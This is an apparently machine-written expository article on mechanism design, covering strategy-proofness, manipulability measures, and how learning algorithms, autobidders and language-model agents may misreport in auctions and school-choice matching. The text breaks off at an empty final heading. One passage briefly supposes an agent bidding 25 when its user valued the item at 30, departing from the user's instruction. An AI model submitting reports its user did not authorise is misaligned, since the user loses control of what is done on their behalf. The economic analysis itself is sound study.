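# Strategic misreporting by AI agents in auctions, matching markets and bargaining

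## Truthful reporting and how agents can depart from it

Auctions, school-assignment procedures and similar institutions decide who gets what using information that only the participants have, such as how much a bidder would pay for an item or which school a family prefers. The organiser has to ask for it, and participants may answer falsely when that serves them better. Since the 1960s, economists have designed rules under which honesty is provably the best choice for a rational participant, meaning one who understands the rules and picks whatever serves them best.

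Software now places many of the bids in online advertising, and researchers are testing language models that bid or rank schools on a person's behalf. An AI agent may not behave like the rational participant assumed in the proof. It may misreport even when honesty would have produced a better result, and the person it acts for may benefit from giving it false instructions.

### Mechanisms and reports

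A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns participants' reports into an outcome, such as who gets an item and what each participant pays. In the economist Leonid Hurwicz's original formulation, which the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) summarises, participants send messages and a pre-specified rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. A participant's *valuation* is what an outcome is truly worth to that participant, and nobody else knows it. In school assignment, participants have a true ranking of schools instead of a valuation. A *report* is whatever the participant submits, whether a bid or a ranking, and a *misreport* is a report that differs from the true valuation or ranking, whether or not the difference is intentional.

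A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if honest reporting is a best choice under some stated assumption about what the others do, usually that they are honest too. It is *strategy-proof* if honest reporting is a best choice whatever the others report. This stronger guarantee matters more when the other participants are unfamiliar software, because nobody has to predict what that software will do. But it covers only participants acting alone. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez's *School Choice* defines strategy-proofness as the property that no student can ever benefit by *unilaterally* misrepresenting her preferences. Two bidders in a strategy-proof auction can still profit by keeping their bids low together.

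The *revelation principle* holds that any equilibrium outcome of a mechanism, where each participant plays a best response to the others, can also be achieved by an incentive-compatible mechanism, which asks participants for their valuations and gives them no reason to lie. The new mechanism takes the honest reports and plays the strategy each participant would have used under the old one. Designers can therefore consider only incentive-compatible mechanisms. If none of these achieves a goal, such as securing every worthwhile voluntary trade between a buyer and a seller with private valuations, then no mechanism does. The argument depends on predicting correctly how participants play. If a participant delegates to an algorithm that plays differently, the prediction fails and the two mechanisms are no longer equivalent.

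### Second-price and first-price auctions

In a *second-price auction*, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For a bidder who values the item at 10, we can compare five possible bids, first against a highest rival bid of 7 and then against one of 12.

| Bid | Gain if the highest rival bid is 7 | Gain if the highest rival bid is 12 |
|---|---|---|
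| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 (honest) | 3 | 0 |
| 11 | 3 | 0 |
| 13 | 3 | −2 |

If the rival bids 7, an honest bid of 10 wins the item at a price of 7, for a gain of 3. Overbidding gives the same result because the price doesn't depend on the winner's own bid. Underbidding also changes nothing unless the bid drops below 7, in which case the bidder loses the item and the gain of 3. If the rival bids 12, an honest bid loses, and so does any underbid. An overbid of 13 wins, but the bidder pays 12 for an item worth 10, for a loss of 2.

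No bid earns more than the honest one in either column, and the same is true for any other rival bid, so the auction is strategy-proof. But honesty is only *weakly* best, because bids of 8 and 11 earn exactly as much as the honest bid in both columns. They earn less only against particular rival bids. If a rival bids 9, a bidder who offered 8 loses the item and misses a gain of 1. If a rival bids 10.50, a bidder who offered 11 pays more than the item is worth. Someone who follows this argument bids 10 without trying to predict rivals' bids, but a program that learns only from its earnings has no reason to prefer 10 to 8 unless a rival's bid falls between them.

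A *first-price auction* differs only in that the winner pays the winning bid. A bidder who values the item at 10 and bids 10 therefore gains nothing even by winning. Bidders instead *shade*, or bid below their valuations, and how far they should shade depends on the competition. Suppose two bidders have valuations that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20, and one of them always bids half of its valuation. If the other has a valuation of 10, a bid of *b*, for any *b* up to 10, wins with probability *b*/10 and has an expected gain of (10 − *b*) × *b*/10, which is largest at *b* = 5. Bidding half of one's valuation is the best response to a rival who does the same, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid rises to two-thirds of the valuation.

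In a first-price auction, the benchmark for an AI bidder is the equilibrium bid. The distance between bid and valuation doesn't mean much by itself, so there is little reason to count a bid of 5 here as dishonest. The benchmark also depends on the set-up. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) gave both of their simulated bidders the same fixed valuation of 1. The only equilibrium of a single auction is then for both to bid the highest permitted amount below 1.

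The two-bidder example illustrates the revelation principle. If the auctioneer charges the winner half of the bid instead of all of it, the auctioneer does the shading for the bidders, and honest bidding becomes the equilibrium. The altered auction is incentive-compatible but not strategy-proof, because against a rival who always bid 4, a bidder with a valuation of 10 would do better to bid just above 4 and pay about 2 than to bid 10 and pay 5.

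### The Boston mechanism and deferred acceptance

School assignment works without prices, but a family can act strategically in how it ranks schools. Suppose three students compete for schools A, B and C, each with one seat. Students 1 and 2 prefer A, then B, then C. Student 3 prefers B, then A, then C. Each school also has a priority order over students, in practice based on factors such as siblings at the school, walking distance and a lottery number. A's order is 1, 2, 3 and B's is 2, 3, 1. C's order does not affect the example.

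The *Boston mechanism*, which Boston used from 1999 in the form that Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez describe, makes every acceptance final. If all three students rank honestly, it runs as follows:

1. Students 1 and 2 apply to A, and student 3 applies to B. A admits student 1, who has the higher priority there, and B admits student 3.
2. Student 2 applies to B. Student 2 comes first in B's priority order, but the seat has gone.
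3. Student 2 applies to C and gets in.

Now suppose student 2 ranks B first. In the first round, students 2 and 3 both apply to B, which admits student 2 on priority. Student 3 finds A full in the second round and ends at C. By misreporting, student 2 gets a second choice instead of a last choice and leaves student 3 worse off.

Real families faced the same problem. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues explain in *The Boston Public School Match* that a Boston student who missed her first choice might find her later choices already filled by students who had ranked them first. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez report that parents there were warned to be careful about how they used their top choices.

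*Deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, has schools hold applicants provisionally and lets a school replace them until the procedure ends. With the same students, all honest, it takes four steps:

1. Students 1 and 2 apply to A, and student 3 applies to B. A holds student 1 and rejects student 2. B holds student 3.
2. Student 2 applies to B. B compares students 2 and 3, holds student 2 and rejects student 3.
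3. Student 3 applies to A, which keeps student 1.
4. Student 3 applies to C. Nobody is left without a place, and the provisional assignments become final.

Student 2 is assigned to B, which the student could get under the Boston mechanism only by misreporting. Ranking A first did not hurt Student 2's chance at B, because a student with higher priority can still claim B's seat at a later step. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students, which was a large part of the case for it. In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to adopt a version of it. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) supports that decision with records of the choices students had submitted.

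### Kinds of agent, and where a false report enters

A *learning algorithm* tries bids, keeps track of what they earn and moves towards the ones that have earned most. The version that Banchio and Skrzypacz used, Q-learning, stores an estimate of what each permitted bid is worth now and in later rounds. It usually plays the bid with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, with no instruction to bid truthfully or to shade. After each round, it uses the result to update the estimate for the bid it played.

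An *autobidder* is software that bids for advertising slots according to an advertiser's instructions. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, describes the process. The advertiser submits a goal and some constraints, for example "as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than 50 each". The software then predicts the value of each slot and calculates a separate bid for it.

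Budget and return constraints change what a good bid is, even when each auction is strategy-proof. An advertiser who wants the largest profit from a fixed budget should bid *v*/(1 + α), where *v* is the valuation of the slot and α is a number that the software raises when spending runs ahead of plan. With *v* = 10 and α = 0.25, the bid is 8. The bid is below the valuation because money spent on this slot can't be used to buy a cheaper one later. An advertiser who wants the most total value, provided it covers total spending, should bid *above* the valuation of individual slots, because the surplus from cheap slots can offset losses on expensive ones. The proof that truthful bidding is optimal in a second-price auction doesn't apply to either advertiser, because it assumes a bidder who cares about the profit from one auction and has no binding budget.

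A *language model* receives the rules and a valuation as text and answers with a bid or a ranking. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had models write a short plan before each decision and found that explaining the same rules differently could change the report. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) treat language models as delegates that make allocation decisions for people, the use that most directly raises the question of misreporting.

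An *agent* usually acts for a *user*, the person or firm whose valuation is at stake. A false report can enter at two places. The user may misreport to the agent, as when an advertiser who would pay up to 50 per sale enters 40. The agent may also misreport to the mechanism by submitting something other than what the user told it, as when a language model knows an item is worth 30 to its user but bids 25 in a second-price auction.

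Strategy-proofness concerns only the report that reaches the mechanism, not what a user tells the agent that submits it. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study users who each enter a valuation into a learning agent, which then bids in a long series of second-price auctions. A user can gain by exaggerating the valuation to the agent, even though the auction gives no bidder a reason to misreport. In a companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), they find that users of learning agents generally have incentives to misreport to them, in other games as well as in auctions.

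In the argument for the revelation principle, the mechanism plays each participant's equilibrium strategy for them, so reporting honestly to it is an equilibrium. If every AI agent faithfully did the same for its user, honesty towards one's own agent would also be an equilibrium among the users. Learning agents do not guarantee this, because the strategies they end up playing depend on how they learn and which other agents they meet.

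### Why an agent misreports

Some misreports are *profitable choices*. Student 2 gets a better school by ranking B first under the Boston mechanism, and a budget-limited advertiser gains by bidding 8 for a slot worth 10. Others are *mistakes*, such as a bid of 13 in the second-price example, which can leave the participant worse off but never better off. A learning algorithm's misreport can also be a *by-product of learning*, which results from how the algorithm updates and not from anyone's choice or miscalculation.

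Kolumbus and Nisan show how this comes about, with a proof for two agents that use multiplicative weights. This method shifts probability towards bids that would have earned more in the past, which keeps *regret* low. Regret is the shortfall against the best single fixed bid. For example, suppose the agents bid for users with valuations of 10 and 5. In the long run, the first agent's bids spread evenly between 5 and 10, because every bid in that range wins at the same price and the method has no basis for favouring 10. Its average bid settles at about 7.5, and an observer who saw only the bids could easily mistake this for deliberate shading.

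Research on people has long faced the same difficulty. In *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, Artemov, Che and He (2017) found that a non-negligible share of applicants to Australian colleges submitted rankings that were unambiguously worse than the honest one, but that most of these errors made no difference to where the applicant ended up. Even these harmless errors mislead an analyst who reads submitted rankings as true preferences, and the paper shows that estimates built on that assumption are less reliable.

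Agents who understand the rules can still make reports that look like errors. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) cites evidence of applicants passing up unconditional tuition waivers and stipends, and argues that both cognitive mistakes and preferences outside the standard model contribute. An applicant who dreads rejection may deliberately rank a favorite school lower because admission is unlikely. Similarly, an autobidder's bid above the valuation looks like a mistake but can make sense if the advertiser asked for total value rather than profit.

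Experiments can be more informative than outcome data because the experimenter assigns the preferences and can include tests. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026), some participants were sure of a seat at their favourite school if they ranked it first. Under deferred acceptance and a variant of it, ranking any other school first was therefore a clear mistake, which students made 33% of the time and parents 8%. The paper concludes that the students' misreports look more like avoidable mistakes and the parents' more deliberate, although both groups submitted the same kind of false ranking.

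Researchers can run a comparable test on software by changing how a decision is presented without changing the incentives. Zhu and colleagues gave four language models a sealed second-price auction, and all four bid below their valuations on average, whereas people in such experiments tend to bid above theirs. They then ran the auction with a rising price, so that the model only had to decide whether to stay or leave. This format is *obviously strategy-proof*, meaning that at any point where a bidder could depart from honest play, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. The underbidding shrank in every model. Because models had no more to gain from underbidding in one format than in the other, most of it was probably error. The researchers deliberately chose models that still made enough errors to study, so the size of the effect does not show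 how large it would be in the most capable systems.

In matching markets, language models do not tell the truth exactly as theory predicts either. Hoshino and colleagues found that top trading cycles, a strategy-proof procedure, did not always produce more honest rankings than a variant of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof. The rate of truth-telling therefore cannot be used to measure a procedure's incentives.

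Investigators studying learning algorithms can go further and rerun the whole market. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran two Q-learning bidders through a million first-price auctions and repeated this 1,000 times. The average bid ended at 0.24 for an item worth 1 to both bidders, while in second-price auctions bids rose to the competitive level. Several explanations fitted this pattern. The algorithms might be better at finding a bid that is best whatever the other bidder does, which exists only in the second-price auction. Or they might get stuck because fewer of the higher bids they try at random pay off in a first-price auction. Or the winner of a first-price auction, who gains by winning as narrowly as possible, might keep pulling bids back down. Banchio and Skrzypacz needed additional simulations to separate these explanations, and the results pointed mainly to the winner's incentive to win narrowly.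 An analyst with only a log of bids from a live auction could not have run those simulations and usually would not know the valuations either.

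## How economists measure the room for manipulation in a mechanism

Two impossibility theorems show that designers often can't find a strategy-proof mechanism that does what they need, so economists have developed several measures for comparing mechanisms that leave some room for profitable misreports. These measures give conflicting results for some mechanisms, partly because they rest on different assumptions about what a participant knows and can work out.

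### Why designers cannot always remove the incentive

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the broader theorem in the 1970s. It concerns rules that use participants' submitted rankings to pick one outcome, such as a committee vote on where to build a hospital. If at least three outcomes can win, participants may hold any strict ranking of them, and the rule does not use chance, then the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships. In a dictatorship, one participant's favourite wins whatever the others report.

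With two participants, Ann and Ben, and three outcomes, the proof takes four steps:

1. If Ann and Ben both rank an outcome first, it wins. Some pair of reports must make that outcome win. If Ann replaces her report in that pair with one that puts the outcome on top, it still wins, because otherwise an Ann who truly held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. The same applies to Ben.
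2. Hold Ann's report fixed and list the outcomes that Ben could obtain by varying his. Under a strategy-proof rule, an honest Ben always gets his favourite from this list. The list includes Ann's first choice, which wins if Ben ranks it first too.
3. The list cannot contain exactly two outcomes. Suppose Ann ranks *a*, *c*, *b*, and the list holds *a* and *b* but not *c*. If Ben ranks *c*, *b*, *a*, he gets *b*. But Ann could have claimed that *c* was her favourite, and *c*, which she prefers to *b*, would have won. A similar argument shows that the list depends only on Ann's first choice, so it makes no difference if she ranks *b* above *c*.
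4. Ben's list therefore contains either Ann's first choice alone or all three outcomes. If this varied with her first choice, she could sometimes gain by naming a false favourite. So either Ann always gets her favourite or Ben always gets his.

The result extends to any number of participants by induction. The theorem doesn't apply to the second-price auction because bidders' rankings of the outcomes are restricted. Each bidder prefers to pay less and doesn't care which rival wins. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students for a similar reason, since each student cares only about her own seat.

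Matching markets where both sides have preferences also leave room for manipulation. A matching is *stable* if nobody has an unacceptable partner and no student and school would both rather have each other than what they got. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no stable procedure is strategy-proof for both sides. Suppose student 1 prefers school A and student 2 prefers school B, while A prefers student 2 and B prefers student 1. One stable matching gives both students their first choice, and the other gives both schools theirs. If the procedure picks the students' favourite, school A can declare student 1 unacceptable, and the only stable matching left gives A student 2. If the procedure picks the schools' favourite, student 1 can get A by listing only A.

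A designer can choose which side of a matching market has the incentive to misreport. In *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England*, Pathak and Sönmez (2013) prove that, of all stable procedures, the one that is strategy-proof for students is also the most open to manipulation by colleges. The clearinghouse that places new doctors in American hospitals accepted this trade-off in 1998, when it switched to a procedure that favours the doctors. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved a separate impossibility result for bargaining between one buyer and one seller.

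Organisers also choose manipulable mechanisms when they could use a strategy-proof one. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) lists several reasons. A first-price auction is easier to explain, and several large display advertising exchanges adopted it because ad buyers thought it more transparent. When bidders want combinations of items, the standard strategy-proof auction requires a bid on every possible bundle, which can be far too much work.

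### Manipulation gain

The most direct measure is the *manipulation gain*, the most that a participant can gain by replacing the honest report with another one. For a participant with valuation *v*, it is

gain(*v*) = max over *r* of E[*u*(*v*, *r*)] − E[*u*(*v*, *v*)],

where *u*(*v*, *r*) is what the participant earns by reporting *r*, and E is the average over the other participants' valuations, which they report honestly. A mechanism is *γ-incentive-compatible* if the gain never exceeds γ for any participant or valuation. Ordinary incentive compatibility is the case γ = 0.

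Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction has a valuation of 0.8 and faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An honest bid of 0.8 earns 0. A bid of *b* wins with probability *b* and earns (0.8 − *b*) × *b* on average, which is largest at *b* = 0.4. The manipulation gain is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. For a valuation of *v*, the gain is *v*²/4, which reaches 0.25 at *v* = 1, so the auction is 0.25-incentive-compatible against such rivals. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives the condition for the best bid against any smooth distribution of rival bids: (*v* − *b*) × *f*(*b*) = *F*(*b*), where *F*(*b*) is the chance that *b* wins and *f*(*b*) is the rate at which that chance rises with the bid.

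The gain from misreporting depends on what the bidder knows and on the competition. If the bidder with a valuation of 0.8 could see the rival's bid first, it would bid just above any rival bid below 0.8 and earn 0.32 on average, twice as much as before. Against a rival who never bids above 0.1, the same bidder could earn about 0.7 by misreporting. Any figure for the gain therefore depends on the assumed population of participants as well as the mechanism.

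The measure also requires numerical payoffs. Auction payoffs can be measured in money, but a school ranking doesn't show how much more a family values its first choice than its second. The size of the gain from misreporting also doesn't show how hard the best misreport is to find.

### Situations in which someone can gain

Pathak and Sönmez compare mechanisms without using numbers or probabilities. They call a set of true preferences *vulnerable* under a mechanism if at least one participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else is honest. Mechanism A is *more manipulable* than mechanism B if every set of preferences that is vulnerable under B is also vulnerable under A, and at least one set is vulnerable only under A.

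They developed the ordering to explain a decision in Chicago. In 2009 about 14,000 students applied for 3,040 places at nine selective high schools, under a version of the Boston mechanism that considered only four choices. Officials noticed that students with high scores were missing out because of how they had ordered their lists. They discarded the rankings and asked everyone to rank again under a new procedure, in which the student with the highest score gets her first choice, the next student gets her highest-ranked school that still has places, and so on. This procedure would be strategy-proof if students could list every school, but Chicago kept the limit of four. A student with a middling score who listed the four most competitive schools could end up without a place at any of the nine. The official letter advised applicants to rank honestly but also to identify schools where they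 had a reasonable chance.

Chicago had replaced one manipulable mechanism with another, but Pathak and Sönmez prove that the old one was more manipulable. They also prove that, when students rank every school, the old mechanism is at least as manipulable as any in a broad class that includes nearly every plausible alternative. Allowing longer lists reduces manipulability further, and Chicago raised its limit to six schools in 2010. England banned the Boston mechanism and its relatives in 2007, and many English authorities moved to a version of deferred acceptance with limited lists, which is also less manipulable. Seattle is the exception among the reforms they collected, because it returned to the Boston mechanism in 2009. A school committee member suggested to them that Seattle's previous system had raised transport costs by encouraging families to choose schools further away.

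For auctions, Pathak and Sönmez use a stricter version of the ordering that also compares the size of the gains. Suppose a seller offers two identical bonds to two bidders. One values a first bond at 10 and a second at 8, and the other wants only one bond and bids 6. In a *pay-as-bid* auction, winners pay their own bids, so the first bidder gains nothing by bidding honestly and winning both bonds for 18. Offering one cent for a single bond would gain almost 10. In a *uniform-price* auction, every winner pays the highest losing bid. Honest bidding wins both bonds at 6 each, for a gain of 6, while bidding for only one bond wins it at a price of 0, for a gain of 10. Misreporting therefore adds almost 10 under pay-as-bid and 4 under uniform pricing. Pathak and Sönmez prove that pay-as-bid is always more manipulable by this measure, which supports the argument Milton Friedman made to Congress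 in 1959 for uniform pricing of US Treasury debt. They also find that early search-advertising auctions, in which advertisers paid their own bids, are more manipulable than the later kind, in which each pays the next-highest bid.

However, the ordering leaves many pairs of mechanisms unranked. If mechanism X is vulnerable in a thousand situations and Y in only one, but X is safe in that one, neither counts as more manipulable. Balcan and colleagues make this objection and add that the basic ordering is a yes-or-no comparison without quantities. In *Incentives in matching markets*, Bonkoungou and Nesterov instead count the participants who have an incentive to misreport, and use the counts to compare admissions systems in cities including New York, Chicago and Denver.

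### Strategy-proofness in the large

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish asked whether the gain from misreporting disappears as a market grows. They assume the other participants' reports are drawn independently from one distribution that gives every possible report some chance. A mechanism is *strategy-proof in the large* if, for every such distribution, the most a participant can expect to gain by misreporting shrinks to zero as the number of participants rises.

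Uniform-price auctions pass this test. In the bond example, the bidder gained under uniform pricing because its own second bid affected the price, which would almost never happen with thousands of bidders. Pay-as-bid auctions fail the test. A bidder who values a bond at 10 when the lowest winning bid is 6 saves nearly 4 by bidding just above 6, and adding more bidders doesn't change that.

The test separates mechanisms whose incentive problems come from market power from those that have them in markets of any size, but it doesn't show how large a market must be for market power to become negligible. It also can't rank two mechanisms that both fail. Pathak and Sönmez point out that both mechanisms fail in their main school-choice cases, including Chicago's.

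The assumption that participants report independently needs more scrutiny when software does the reporting. If thousands of advertisers use a few vendors' bidding programs, their bids may rise and fall together, and a market with many advertisers could behave like one with a few. A result for large markets of independent bidders would then give little reassurance that the room for manipulation is small.

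### Obvious manipulations

Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill started from the observation that people don't take every opportunity to manipulate. Under their definition, published in 2020, a misreport is an *obvious manipulation* if its best possible outcome is better than the best from reporting honestly, or its worst possible outcome is better than the worst from reporting honestly. A mechanism is *not obviously manipulable* if no participant ever has such a misreport.

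The Boston mechanism fails this test in the earlier school example, because student 2 can improve their worst case by misreporting. An honest ranking can leave the student with C, their last choice, while ranking B first guarantees B. Pay-as-bid auctions also fail, because an honest bidder can never gain anything, while one who bids below their true value might. *Worst-case Strategy-proofness* (2026) lists uniform-price auctions and the version of deferred acceptance in which schools make the offers as passing, although neither is strategy-proof.

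*Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (Troyan, 2022) applies the definition to a procedure that assigns students to schools so that, on average, they get schools as high on their lists as possible. Teach for America, which places teachers in American schools, uses this type of procedure. A small example shows how a student can manipulate it and why doing so is risky. Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each, students 1 and 2 both prefer A to B and B to C, and student 1 considers falsely ranking B last.

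| Student 3's ranking | Student 1 honestly reports A, B, C | Student 1 reports A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | A or B, by lottery | A for certain |
| B, A, C | A or C, by lottery | C for certain |

If student 3 wants C, the lie makes B look like a bad match for student 1, so student 2 goes there instead. If student 3 wants B, the lie makes C look like an acceptable second choice for student 1, who then has to take it. The misreport improves neither the best case nor the worst, and Troyan proves that this is true of every misreport under the procedure.

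Troyan and Morrill grounded the definition in a theory of limited reasoning. They proved that obvious manipulations are exactly those a participant can recognise from the range of outcomes each report might bring, without knowing how the outcome depends on the others' reports. They had in mind a neighbourhood parents' group that keeps track of past rankings and assignments but doesn't understand the algorithm.

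In some settings, nearly every mechanism passes the test for not being obviously manipulable. Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura (2026), in *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles*, study markets in which each participant starts out owning one item, such as a house, and the mechanism reassigns the items. They consider mechanisms that never leave anyone worse off than at the start and never leave two participants who would both gain by swapping. Under a mild condition on preferences, none of these mechanisms is obviously manipulable, so the test can't rank them.

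Doi and colleagues then strengthen the test to cover misreports by groups. When participants may hold any strict ranking, only one of these mechanisms passes, top trading cycles. In it, everyone points to the owner of their favourite remaining item, and any participants who form a closed loop trade and leave. Doi and colleagues also show that a mechanism can pass the stronger test without being strategy-proof, so passing does not rule out profitable misreports by individuals, and that a strategy-proof mechanism can fail it.

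### Obvious strategy-proofness

Shengwu Li's measure sorts mechanisms that are already strategy-proof by how easily a participant can see that they are. The worst outcome from honesty must be at least as good as the best outcome from any departure, as in the rising-price auction described earlier. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2015) illustrates this with a bidder who values an item at $10.

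In the rising-price format, called an ascending clock auction, a bidder who values the item at $10 earns nothing by leaving while the price is below $10. Staying with a plan to leave at $10 can't lose money and may earn a profit. Once the price passes $10, staying can only lose money or break even, so the bidder never has to think about what the others will do.

In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder who values the item at $10 may be tempted to bid $11, because an $11 bid might win at $6 and a $10 bid might lose. To see the mistake, the bidder has to reason case by case and recognise that whenever $11 would win at $6, $10 would too. Li proves that honest play is obviously best exactly when a participant who cannot make this kind of inference can still recognise it as best. In laboratory tests with people, Li compared three pairs of mechanisms that should give identical results. Participants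 played honestly significantly more often in the obviously strategy-proof mechanism of each pair, even after five rounds with feedback.

Few mechanisms are obviously strategy-proof. Li shows that no obviously strategy-proof procedure can reproduce top trading cycles with three or more participants. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof*, reach a similar conclusion for deferred acceptance, although special priority orders allow exceptions. The sealed second-price auction and the first-price auction both fail, so the measure does not distinguish between them, even though only the first-price auction gives bidders a reason to misreport.

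The measure also covers only one kind of difficulty. A participant may not need to reason about other people's choices but still have to plan many of her own moves ahead. Pycia and Troyan (2016), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, therefore define a family of standards, including obvious strategy-proofness, that differ in how much foresight they require.

### Estimating the gain when nobody can derive it

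The manipulation gain in the first-price example had a formula because there was one rival with a known bid distribution. In most real mechanisms, an analyst has to estimate the gain. Balcan and colleagues start with a sample of the other participants' valuations. For each pair of true valuation and misreport, they calculate how much the misreport would have gained on average over the sample, then take the largest average as their estimate. More data makes the estimate more accurate. For a first-price auction of one item, the bound on the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

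A computer can't try every possible misreport, and those it skips may be the profitable ones. Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with a bidder in a first-price auction who values the item at 1, and a search that tries only bids of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the sampled rival bids are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the search finds a gain of 0.25, close to the true maximum of 0.3. If the sampled rival bids all lie between 0.775 and 0.85, a bid just above 0.85 always wins and earns almost 0.15. The search finds no gain in this case, because bids of 0.75 or less always lose and a bid of 1 wins without profit, so the auction wrongly appears incentive-compatible.

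The error arises because a bidder's payoff jumps when its bid overtakes a rival's. A grid works well if these jumps are spread out and badly if many fall between the same two grid points. Balcan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on how valuations vary, bunching is limited enough for a fine grid to be reliable. Their method doesn't provide a guarantee against every possible set of rivals, because a sample can't establish the worst case. It also requires a sample of true valuations, but the operator of a first-price auction sees only bids, which bidders have already set below their valuations.

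An advertiser has the opposite problem, since it knows its own valuation but not how the platform sets prices. In 2018, Sébastien Lahaie and colleagues developed tests for such buyers. The buyer raises or lowers its bids in some auctions and checks whether it does better than with honest bids. Testing over time matters because a platform may use today's bids to set tomorrow's minimum prices, which gives the buyer a reason to underbid today even if each auction on its own is strategy-proof.

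Estimation matters most when a computer has designed the auction. In 2019 Paul Dütting and colleagues trained neural networks that take in bids and produce an allocation and payments. The training rewards revenue and penalises *regret*, here the average manipulation gain over sampled valuations, not the regret of a learning algorithm. People can't tell by inspecting such a network whether honesty is optimal, so the reported regret is the main evidence that it nearly is.

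That evidence depends on how well the search finds profitable misreports. The true gain is the maximum over all misreports, so a search that tries only some of them can underestimate it but, apart from sampling error, can't overestimate it. A search that improves a misreport in small steps can stall where nearby reports all earn the same, or stop at a report that beats its neighbors but isn't the best overall. Training may make the underestimation worse, because it removes the gains that the search finds and leaves any others in place. Dube calls this underestimation a known problem and corrects for it when estimating the gain available to people who delegate to software. Averaging can also hide large but rare gains. If one valuation in a thousand allows a gain of 1 and the rest allow none, the average regret is only 0.001.

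### Agents that can try thousands of reports

Obvious manipulability and obvious strategy-proofness assume a participant who can't work through the others' possible reports case by case. The other three measures don't assume this, because they depend on whether a profitable misreport exists or how much it earns, and searching better only brings a participant closer to that misreport. Software can easily do the case-by-case reasoning. With the rules and a sample of past reports, an agent could run the calculation that Balcan and colleagues propose for auditors and submit whichever report comes out best.

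For an agent that searches thoroughly, the two measures can rank mechanisms wrongly. The uniform-price auction is not obviously manipulable, but the bidder in the bond example loses 4 by bidding honestly, and a program that tried a few hundred alternatives against likely rival bids would find the better one. The ascending clock auction is obviously strategy-proof and the sealed second-price auction is not, yet the manipulation gain is zero in both, so the agent would have no reason to misreport in either.

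But even if an agent can search for profitable lies with little compute, the search doesn't give it information about the other participants. Suppose student 1 in the rank-minimising example thinks student 3's two possible rankings are equally likely. The lie leaves the chance of getting A at one-half and replaces a one-quarter chance of B with an extra one-quarter chance of C. More computing doesn't make that a good trade. Troyan cites a more general result by Clayton Featherstone, that honesty is at least as good as any misreport under this procedure when students know too little to distinguish their prospects at one school from those at another. This protection weakens if the agent has years of admissions data.

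Much of the software now in use also doesn't search thoroughly for profitable misreports. Learning algorithms like those Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated don't consider a bid's best and worst cases or the reasoning behind it. Language models can respond to an auction's format much as people do, although Zhu and colleagues note that more capable models already bid close to truthfully, so a simpler format would help them little. The measures based on limited reasoning may therefore still predict which mechanisms weaker agents get wrong. The manipulation gain is a better guide for agents with good data and plenty of computing power, as long as it is estimated with a search at least as thorough as theirs.

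Obvious strategy-proofness has a second justification that doesn't depend on the bidder's abilities. Li proves that the obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are also those an organiser can run when participants can each enforce only the promises they could catch the organiser breaking. In a sealed second-price auction, a dishonest auctioneer could invent a rival bid just below the winner's, and a bidder who expected this would bid below their valuation. In a clock auction, staying until the price reaches one's valuation remains the best plan even if some of the other bidders don't exist.

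## What theory says about learning algorithms in truthful auctions

Honest bidding is provably the best strategy in a second-price auction, but learning algorithms choose bids based on past earnings, so they won't necessarily bid honestly. Theorists have shown that several standard algorithms learn to bid honestly in some settings. In others, the losing bidder keeps bidding below its valuation however long the auctions continue, and rivals or sellers can exploit the way the algorithms learn.

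### Regret and mean-based learning

Suppose a bidder takes part in *T* auctions. Let *u*ₜ(*b*) be what a bid of *b* would have earned in round *t*, given what the rivals bid, and let *b*ₜ be the bid the algorithm placed. Its *regret* is

*R*(*T*) = max over *b* of Σ *u*ₜ(*b*) − Σ *u*ₜ(*b*ₜ),

where both sums run over all *T* rounds. A *no-regret* algorithm keeps this total small enough that the average, *R*(*T*)/*T*, falls towards zero as *T* grows, whatever the rivals do. For standard algorithms the total grows roughly with the square root of *T*, so four times as many rounds halve the average. The guarantee concerns only earnings, and an algorithm can meet it with bids far from the valuation.

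Many of the theorems also require the algorithm to be *mean-based*, a property defined in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017). Such an algorithm rarely plays a bid whose record is clearly worse than another's. Formally, let σₜ(*b*) be the total that bid *b* would have earned up to round *t*. An algorithm is *γ-mean-based* if it plays bid *a* with probability at most γ whenever σₜ(*a*) is more than γ*T* below σₜ(*b*) for some other bid *b*. It is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as *T* grows. Multiplicative weights is mean-based, and so are common variants of EXP3, a related algorithm that observes only the result of the bid it placed.

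### Multiplicative weights, round by round

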